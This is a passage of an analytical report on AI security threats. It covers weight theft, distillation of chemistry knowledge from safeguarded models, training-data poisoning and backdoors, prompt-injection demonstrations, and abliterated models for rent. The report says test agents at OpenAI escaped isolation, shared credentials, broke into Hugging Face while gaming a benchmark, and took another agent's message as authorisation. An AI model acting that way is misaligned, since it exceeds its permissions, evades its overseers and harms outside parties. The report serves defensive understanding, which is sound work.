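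The filtered model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, in 19% of tasks against 9.5%. Yet filtering prevented only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that unfiltered training added to Kimi K3's score, or about a sixth. Most of the new hacking ability apparently came from learning to program and to work through long tasks.

An attacker might also make up the difference by trying more often. If attempts were independent, a score of 81% with three attempts would mean a 42% chance of success on each one, and five attempts would raise the overall chance to about 94%. The actual gain would be smaller, as it was for repeated hijacking attempts, but two more attempts take very little effort.

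Filtering may have looked weaker in this case than it could be, for two reasons. First, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it presumably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of pre-training. Second, Moonshot kept all the general programming data, since a model that could not program would have had few users.

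The unfiltered version gives a rough idea of what an attacker could gain by training the filtered model on the removed security material, since it shows what Moonshot itself gained from that material. Few attackers could afford training on the same scale, and they might gain at most another ten points or so this way. Filtering seems worth doing here because it is cheap, but the filtered model is still a very capable hacking tool and is publicly available.

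Moonshot defends the release partly by arguing that open-weight models also help people find flaws in their own software, including old programs that rarely get attention. This is true, and a stricter filter would reduce that benefit, because a model that cannot recognise an exploitable flaw cannot help anyone fix it.

### Before the weights go out

Since protection inside the weights is weak, some proposals change how the model is released. The simplest is to offer a new model through the developer's own service first and publish the weights later, as Z.ai and Moonshot both did. The developer can then see how people misuse the model while it can still be withdrawn. A delay of two weeks is short for this, especially if attackers know they only have to wait.

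Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to release a model only in part. A developer could keep some layers of the network on its own servers, so that nobody can run the model without the developer's involvement. This slows the model down, because each new piece of text requires an exchange with the server, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also tie the model to special hardware, or encrypt it so that it runs only on inputs the developer has approved. Current methods for such encryption can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many. None of these would be an open-weight release in the usual sense, though they might be useful as a trial period before one.

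The other proposal is for every developer to do what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a developer must assess every model that others could plausibly make from the one it releases. It says malicious fine-tuning tests are necessary before release and should also cover other changes, such as merging the model with another or planting hidden behaviour in it. Such tests do not make the weights safer, but they can give a developer reason not to publish them. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

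## Theft, copying and planted behaviour: does the division hold?

A developer that keeps its weights private needs to worry about how well they resist tampering only if someone else gets a copy. A thief may steal the file, though, and paying customers can train other models on the answers they receive. Dividing the threats into hijacked systems and attacker-built models also assumes that the legitimate owner starts with a sound model and that somebody intends the harm, and both assumptions sometimes fail.

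### Stealing the weights

A thief has to succeed only once, because a copy of the weights works as well as the original. The developer therefore has to protect every machine that holds the weights, including training clusters, customer-facing servers and backups, and the accounts of everyone who can read them. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expects this to become rarer.

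The usual scale for security against weight theft comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably keep out. At Security Level 1 (SL1) those attackers are amateurs, at SL3 they are cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and at SL5 they are states that make the theft a top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for the highest level. It claims only that such security "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

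Anthropic has been fairly open about how far below that level it is. In 2025 it introduced protections called ASL-3, which it considered suitable against sophisticated attackers other than states. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, the protections are currently meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can withstand those attackers. Yet according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's safety policy recommends that the industry as a whole guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4.

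One of Anthropic's ten main controls limits how much data can leave its systems. Suppose the weights take up $S$ bytes, the thief can compress them by a factor $c$, and $r$ bytes a second can go out unnoticed. The theft then takes

$$T = \frac{S}{c\,r}$$

seconds. A trillion weights at one byte each, leaving at 100,000 bytes a second, would take 116 days. If the thief compressed them tenfold it would take 12 days, so advances in compression can cancel much of the benefit of a stricter limit. The limit also does nothing about an insider who walks out with a disk. For that, Anthropic requires two people to approve access to the weights. The public version of its report withholds caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strong the whole arrangement is. Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of further improvements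 by July 2027.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key for its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. They had access to the model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If the contractors had copied the weights instead, cancelling a key would not have stopped them from using the model.

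Few of the defences against hijacking or misuse still work after a model's weights are stolen. The filters and account checks stay on the developer's servers. Resistance to prompt injection now protects the thief, who runs the agents. The trained refusals come with the weights, but the thief can remove them cheaply. The stolen copy does still lack any knowledge that the developer filtered out before training. The thief also has to pay for the hardware to run a very large model, and does not receive the next version.

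Thieves can steal the methods behind a model as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal these methods, which are spread across source code, documents and people's heads. Somebody could give some of them away in a brief conversation, which limits on outgoing data wouldn't prevent. But a thief who has only the methods still has to pay to train a model.

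### Copying ability through ordinary questions

Distillation gives an attacker some of a well-guarded model's abilities without a break-in. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the MATS training programme, Anthropic and Scale AI tested whether distillation could transfer a dangerous ability from such a model to an open-weight one. They started with open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed. These models comply with requests for help with chemical weapons but usually lack the knowledge to answer coherently. The researchers put thousands of harmless chemistry questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model, after screening out subjects that might directly help a weapon-maker. They trained the open-weight models on the answers and tested them on eight tasks related to chemical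 weapons.

They measured success as the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here $m$ is a model's score on the tasks, $W$ is the weak open-weight model before training, $F$ is the same model after training, and $S$ is the strong closed model without its safeguards. If the weak model scored 2, the strong one 4 and the trained one 2.8, training would have recovered 40% of the gap.

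The actual figure was 39% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 25% for the smallest model in the study. Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained the models on chemistry textbooks, and on answers that the open-weight models had written themselves. Neither helped much, and scores sometimes fell, so most of the gain must have come from the stronger model's answers.

These percentages come from a language model that graded the written instructions against reference answers. Nobody tried the instructions out, so the percentages do not measure anyone's ability to make a weapon. The grader agreed with human specialists 88% of the time about which of two answers was better, but it marked answers down for only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. In this field, one wrong detail can make a whole set of instructions useless. The result does show that knowledge moved from one model to the other,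 which the provider was trying to prevent.

Refusals did not stop this because they apply to one request at a time, and each request was harmless. A stricter system did not stop it either. Anthropic had built a demonstration version of Claude with extra filters, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It refused 99.92% of the researchers' original questions, including a request to name the easiest and safest chemical to make. The researchers then asked about everyday subjects that draw on the same science and collected 4,035 answers. Training on those answers recovered 49% of the gap. To prevent this, the provider would have had to refuse many people with ordinary reasons for asking.

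The safeguards had some effect. When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on harmful answers, it recovered 51% of the gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 34% for a matching set of harmless ones. But progress in closed models outweighed this effect. When the harmless answers came from the newer Claude 4 Opus, Llama recovered 71% of the same gap. An open-weight model can therefore become more dangerous after its release, even if its developer never changes it, because another company has released a model whose answers are better training data. This is a problem for developers that test a model's worst case before publishing its weights, since the worst case is likely to get worse afterwards.

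Harmless answers from more remote sciences recovered only 7% to 17% of the gap, so a provider could perhaps restrict a narrow field to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and leave the rest of science open. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest such vetting but don't expect it to be a complete solution.

The large distillation campaigns known so far have had other aims. Anthropic's (2026) report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 lists distillation among the activities the company disrupted. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that Anthropic accuses seven laboratories based in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu, of distillation attacks since February. These companies want better products, and Anthropic competes with them. Raffel (2026), a machine-learning researcher, cautions in *Updates, August 2026* that people who make such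 accusations are likely to exaggerate the danger. Still, some of these companies publish their models' weights, so anyone who downloads them could get whatever hacking ability the companies copied.

Anthropic seems to have designed its defences mainly against such companies. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copied model really improves at coding, hacking or biology. Kaunismaa and colleagues needed fewer than half as many answers to recover 49% of the gap in their narrow field. The comparison is loose, since one transcript of an agent at work can be much longer than one answer. Still, a small group with a single harmful purpose may need much less material than a company that wants a good all-round model.

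The defences make transcripts less useful for training. Customers see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and on Claude Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases much of what Claude writes between tool uses. Anthropic tested this by training models on the altered transcripts. The gains from training fell clearly for coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic describes the protection as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round it. It probably wouldn't have prevented what Kaunismaa and colleagues did, because they trained on the final answers, which a provider can hardly paraphrase enough to make them useless for training without annoying its customers.

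While an attacker is copying a model by distillation, the provider can treat the copying much like any other account abuse, by looking for patterns across many requests and closing accounts. Once the copying is finished, the attacker has a model that works without the provider. Distillation resembles theft in this respect, but it produces a weaker model, and the provider may not notice the copying.

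### Models that are hostile from the start

Theft and distillation begin with a model that works as its developer intended. An attacker who poisons the training data makes the model hostile before its owner deploys it. The owner holds the weights and gives the instructions, and may not know that anything is wrong.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call an AI system's freedom from secret or unauthorised changes its integrity. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. Subversion comes in three forms:

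- **Systematic bias**, such as a consistent slant towards one government's views. Testers can find it by asking the model many political questions, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be.
- **Backdoors**, which make a model behave badly only when it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a sign that it is working on government software. Attackers can already plant these. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably see nothing unusual.
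- **Secret loyalties**, which need no trigger and lead the model to adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the gravest long-term danger, but think that current models are not yet capable of it.

An attacker's easiest way in is through pre-training data, since much of it comes from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without access to DeepSeek, placed text in public code repositories that later became part of the training data for the company's R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety training.

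Filters catch some of the poison, but they would have to be extraordinarily good. In experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and larger models did not need more. If a filter removes a share $f$ of the malicious documents, the attacker has to plant

$$n = \frac{250}{1-f}$$

of them to get 250 through. That is 25,000 documents against a filter that catches 99%, and 250,000 against one that catches 99.9%. For an imagined model with five trillion parameters, Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even the larger number would make up only 0.00029% of the training text. This assumes that 250 documents would still suffice for a model almost 400 times as large as the biggest in the experiments, which nobody has shown. The attacker also cannot tell in advance which documents the developer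 will collect.

Post-training data gives an attacker more precise control, but most of it is private, so the attacker usually needs an insider. An insider can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them, and companies may check this data less carefully than text from the internet. Some recent methods hide the poison almost completely. In one, called Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to identify the poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. An attacker could also train a poisoned model separately and replace the real one with it. Developers can detect this fairly easily by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version.

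Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, because they have the money, patience and a record of sabotaging other countries' technology. They rate insiders as moderately likely, and worry especially about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Terrorists might try crude poisoning of public data, but would be less likely to succeed. A misaligned AI agent that helps to train its successor might also pass on its own aims. Banerjee and Aarne give little attention to ordinary cybercriminals, because ransomware is a much easier way to make money.

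Developers' existing protections are poorly suited to the attackers on this list. Anthropic's weight security is meant to stop criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, the groups Banerjee and Aarne fear most. The protections are also designed to prevent theft of the weights, whereas these attackers want to plant behaviour in the model. Some controls help against both threats. For example, if two people must approve any access to the weights, a lone insider can neither copy nor replace them.

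Training against prompt injection works less well against backdoors. Suppose the firm with the merger mail runs its email agent on a model with a backdoor. The attacker sends a message containing the trigger, and the agent forwards the documents. From outside this looks like prompt injection, but the trigger may be an innocent phrase that no detector would flag as an instruction. The theft would still be stopped if a person had to approve mail to new recipients. A design such as CaMeL would also help if only the model that reads the mail had the backdoor. But if the planning model had a secret loyalty, it could write a harmful plan before any outsider sent a message.

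Banerjee and Aarne want developers to secure their training systems, audit the data, examine the finished model, and then restrict and monitor it in use in case it has been compromised. They consider all four kinds of work underdeveloped. They also suggest that governments buy AI from several developers and use one company's model to check another's work. This would protect against a plot inside a single company, but would be less useful against poisoned public data that all the companies had collected.

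### A break-in with no attacker

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

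The trouble had begun in May, when agents in training received tasks they could not complete because they could not reach the files they needed. One agent left a note asking for a missing file on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. Agents also discovered how to reach the internet through the server and shared the method with each other. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the server after an outage, incidentally erasing the messages, and testing resumed. Within a day or so, the agents had set up a new message board.

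On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face access credentials that their owners had exposed online, and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security team started investigating on July 19 and connected the two events a day later.

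The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

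Neither threat model covers this incident. OpenAI controlled the weights and had given the agents their tasks, so no outsider had hijacked them, and no one had set out to build a harmful model. OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to its own training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a broken or impossible task. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it exploited a flaw to copy the original and received a high reward. This sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. The effect was similar to that of poisoned post-training data, though the bad examples came from the developer's own faulty tasks.

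Hijacking and the incident share a mechanism. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't seem to cover that. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent took this for authorisation and continued. As in a prompt injection, it obeyed text from a source with no authority over it. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such messages, so work against hijacking should help here as well. But it will not be enough, because GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation that OpenAI had hardened against injection with GPT-Red, still played a part in the incident, though a smaller one, and the agents had started looking for ways out before anyone persuaded them.

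The most useful measures were those that work regardless of why a model misbehaves. OpenAI first cut the test machines off from the network and removed the package server. It then shut down the family of models behind the attack, moved their weights into restricted storage and stopped training anything derived from them. OpenAI could do all this because it had the only copies. It also found that its monitor for the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, if it had been switched on for these tests. Later runs of ExploitGym showed that using the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

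People still had to act on the alarms. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the test and decided not to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Anthropic had this problem too. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on July 30 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models under test had entered real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside test environment left them connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute had similar results in late July, when it deliberately gave models internet access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the institute ran one challenge 122 times and that a model acted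 against real targets in ten of those runs. In most of these tests, as in OpenAI's, the developers or testers had removed safeguards on purpose. Customers normally get a system with more safeguards, but a criminal who has removed an open-weight model's refusals also lacks those protections, and might start an attack that goes further than intended.

### Two kinds of threat, or two stages?

The four cases differ in how control is lost, but defenders' options afterwards depend mostly on who holds a working copy of the model.

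| Case | Where control first fails | Who has the harmful model afterwards | What still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hijacking | In use | The operator | Permissions, logs, shutdown |
| Weight theft | In storage | The thief | Knowledge left out of training, hardware costs, well-defended targets |
| Distillation | In use, through customer accounts | The copier | The same as after theft; closing accounts limits further copying |
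| Poisoned training | In training | The legitimate owner, unknowingly | Permissions, monitoring, replacing the model |
| The Hugging Face incident | In training and testing | The developer | Isolation, monitoring, shutdown, locking up the weights |

This suggests treating the division as two stages at which control can be lost. In the first, a system acts against its owner's wishes, but the owner can still restrict it, watch it and turn it off. In the second, somebody else has a model they can run without the owner. Weight theft and distillation both lead from the first stage to the second. Poisoned models and the agents in the Hugging Face incident remain in the first stage. Measures designed for hijacked agents work on them to a useful degree, even though nobody has hijacked them in the ordinary sense.

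A hijacking is easier to recover from than a theft, because attackers keep a stolen model indefinitely, just as they keep a released one. Suppose hijackers take over a company's agents once a month and the company needs a day to regain control. The hijackers then control the agents about 3% of the time, every year. If thieves have a 3% chance each year of copying a developer's weights, the chance that somebody has a copy is 3% after one year but 26% after ten. The real difference is smaller because old models lose value, but it could still matter a great deal if the model was dangerous enough in its first year.

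The word "stages" is slightly misleading, because a criminal who downloads an open-weight model starts in the second stage, and the thief of the merger mail can finish in the first. The right repair also still depends on the cause. A company can train an agent to ignore planted emails, but that won't remove a backdoor, and auditing data won't fix a test that rewards cheating.

But treating the threats as stages makes it easier to see that defending against one can increase the incentive for another, which a developer could miss if it budgets for them separately. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes its transcripts harder to learn from, because the other ways of getting an unguarded model will become more difficult. A developer that makes its deployed systems harder to abuse therefore also has to spend more on guarding the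 weights.

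## What attackers have hijacked and built so far

Most documented misuse of AI has come through ordinary accounts with AI companies, rather than through hijacked agents or models that attackers built. The main exception is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, in which hackers hijacked one of the exchange's AI tools. Thousands of models that don't refuse harmful requests are free to download, but investigators have connected few crimes to them. This may be because criminals seldom use these models, or because almost nobody can tell when they do.

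News about AI attacks mixes four kinds of event that support very different conclusions:

- In a demonstration, researchers show that an attack works, normally without causing a loss.
- Criminals' tools and attempts show that they are interested, but an attempt may have failed and a tool may not work.
- In a case of confirmed harm, somebody has lost money, data or control of a system.
- Account misuse means that a customer uses an AI service for a harmful purpose. It can cause serious harm too, but the customer neither takes over someone else's agent nor gets hold of the weights.

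### Hijacked agents

One of the best-known demonstrations is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. A single email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send out confidential data from the recipient's files and messages, without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The fix evidently did not remove the general weakness, since the ReLeak methods for extracting data through Microsoft's assistant appeared a year and a half later.

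Researchers have since turned to agents that write and run code. Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet Security planted instructions in the reports of a popular error-tracking tool. When a developer asked an agent to fix the errors, the agent ran the attacker's code with all the developer's permissions. The attack worked 85% of the time across the most popular coding agents. Tenet found 2,388 organisations open to the attack and confirmed the weakness on more than 100 real targets.

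That 85% is far higher than the rates below 1% that the best models achieve in Gray Swan's benchmark, probably because Tenet's agents were supposed to act on what the error reports contained. The developer had in effect told the agent to do whatever the report recommended, and an agent has no good way to tell a real recommendation from a planted one. The agents followed planted recommendations even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. However, the 2,388 organisations are only potential victims, and Tenet sells security for AI agents.

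Two demonstrations from the summer of 2026 involved weaknesses outside the model itself. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's service for building workplace agents that an attacker could have exploited with one phishing link. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 web domains whose guidance for AI agents referred to unclaimed names, which criminals could exploit to get agents to install malware.

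*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. Some attempts were already under way. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. In the same week, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company ESET had found a large rise in malicious toolsets for agents in public software repositories. These planted pages and toolsets show intent, but no one loses money unless an agent follows their instructions.

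A Russia-aligned group used injection to try to disrupt the AI tools that defenders use to examine suspicious code. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the group put text about nuclear weapons in its malware. Presumably the group hoped that the defenders' model would refuse to keep reading. If so, it was exploiting the model's safety training. This is hijacking only in a loose sense, because the attacker wants the defender's AI to stop working rather than to do something for the attacker.

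### The Binance theft

The Binance theft is the clearest case of confirmed harm. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). In November, the news site Futurism reported on Binance's investigation, describing the hijacking of an AI tool and months of preparation that included sham job interviews.

In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element of the attack was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance. He said the hackers didn't need AI for the other steps.

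This describes hijacking well in general, since the attacker borrows both the model and its access. But even if a step is the only new one in an attack, the attack may be impossible without it. How much of the $6.3 billion to attribute to the hijacking depends on whether the hackers had another way to reach the funds. They may well have had one, since North Korean hackers robbed cryptocurrency exchanges many times before the exchanges had AI agents.

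Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that another cryptocurrency theft, even a very large one, is a poor indicator of new harm to society from AI because the industry has such a long history of hacks.

### Altered models on the open market

The supply of altered models is much easier to document than their use. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. The site took down one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

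The figure of 6,500 does not measure danger very well. Several entries may be versions of the same model, and many altered models are probably too small to help with a serious attack. People also download them to write fiction, avoid needless refusals or test their own systems. But the count leaves out altered models that people have kept private, and any number of criminals can use the same capable model.

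Buyers who lack the hardware for a large model can now rent one. Abliteration.ai, an American company founded in March 2026, announced its second large model on August 31. According to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒, the company made it by removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released earlier that month. The company offers the model for offensive hacking and testing other AI systems. The model still won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that a US company was selling dangerous capabilities without oversight.

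The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at security testers, researchers and defence contractors, and there is no reason to think that most customers are criminals. Professional testers need a model that will carry out attacks, but criminals need the same model.

Abliteration.ai also has a competitor, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router*, which offers altered versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through one connection. In Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, the original V4.1 Flash did slightly better than the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's restraint therefore does little to limit a customer who can rent a slightly better hacking model from AllModels with its refusals already removed.

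In June, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon had described a surge in AI crime tools sold on the dark web. But a tool advertised as a criminal AI may not contain an altered model. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two versions of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, and found that both were jailbroken front ends for existing models. One ran on Grok, xAI's closed model, so its buyers were misusing an ordinary service through a middleman. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

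### Looking for confirmed crimes

The strongest evidence of crimes committed with altered models concerns images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were fine-tuning open-weight image generators to make sexual abuse material showing real children. These offenders changed the weights for a criminal purpose and ran the models on their own computers, so the cases fit the definition of an attacker-built model exactly. Tools for similar crimes are still widely available. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, July 2026) reported that researchers found most of Hugging Face's models would generate sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent.

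There seems to be no equally clear public case of a serious crime committed with an altered language model. Three incidents come close, but each is hard to classify.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware called LameHug. It requested commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran them on the victim's computer. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. The attackers could have modified the model, but they used it unaltered through Hugging Face's online service.

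A month later ESET announced PromptLock, which it believed was the first AI-driven ransomware. The malware used gpt-oss and needed no account with an AI company. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built as a demonstration.

The third incident did cause harm. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of login credentials. But a team of agents is mostly software around a model, and the same software could use a jailbroken commercial account, a rented model or one on the criminal's own machine. The speed of the attack is evidence that agents are useful to thieves, but it doesn't indicate where thieves get their models.

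### What account holders have done

Misuse by customers is much better documented, because providers investigate it and publish reports. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, with some ransom demands above $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group got into a few of them, and Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work.

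The hackers in the November case persuaded Claude to help by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a legitimate security company. They had not hijacked another customer's agent or obtained Claude's weights. Anthropic could therefore study their requests, warn the victims and close the accounts. It also noticed that Claude had sometimes overstated its findings and made up login details, and that these errors slowed the group down. Attackers using their own private model would have kept such errors secret.

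More recent reports cover a wider range of harm. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* begins with the September 2026 revelation that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Such work is still far from an actual weapon, so this is misuse without confirmed injury.

In October OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under those names. They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments,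 but these seem to have attracted little attention.

Violent groups also use AI. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses it in both combat and daily operations. However, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that many of the expected threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

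The two articles can be reconciled. A chatbot is cheap and needs no technical skill, so the sceptical argument is a reason to expect terrorists to use one for everyday work. It gives less reason to expect them to retrain a model with trillions of weights, but it doesn't rule out their renting an altered one, since renting has become almost as simple as opening an ordinary account.

### How far behind an attacker's own model is

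An attacker who wants to run a model privately has to accept an older level of ability. One way to measure this is

$$L(s) = t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

where $t_{\text{closed}}(s)$ is the date when a closed model first reached a score $s$, and $t_{\text{open}}(s)$ is the date when an open-weight model did. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

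Epoch AI published its estimate on October 16, a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was far better than Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws. The lag in cybersecurity may have shrunk since. Removing a model's refusals probably takes little time, since Abliteration.ai was selling its version of GLM-5.3 within a month of the original's release.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute can be used to check these lags. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. An open-weight model should have done the same by July if the general three-month lag applied, or by October or November if the cybersecurity lag did.

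The July date was too early, since Kimi K3 got only about halfway through an attack on average in that month's British and American government tests, apparently on the same network. It is still unclear whether the later date was right. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, just in time, but nobody appears to have published a result for it on this network. Its high score on Moonshot's own test is only indirect evidence, because an attack on a network takes many more steps.

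On December 1 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models had compromised a much harder network in every completed run. Adding the same six or seven months gives a rough forecast of June or July 2027 for an open-weight model to do this, or somewhat earlier counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An attacker with private weights would automatically be free of the safeguards but couldn't count on an undefended network or extra access.

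The lag also overstates what a criminal gives up by using a private model, because it is measured against the best closed models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, so a criminal could not sign up for it. A fairer comparison is with the best closed model that a criminal can both reach and jailbreak.

### What each route costs

FAR.AI has estimated how much jailbreaking costs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading closed models in July with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Universal jailbreaks are useful to attackers because they can be reused for other requests.

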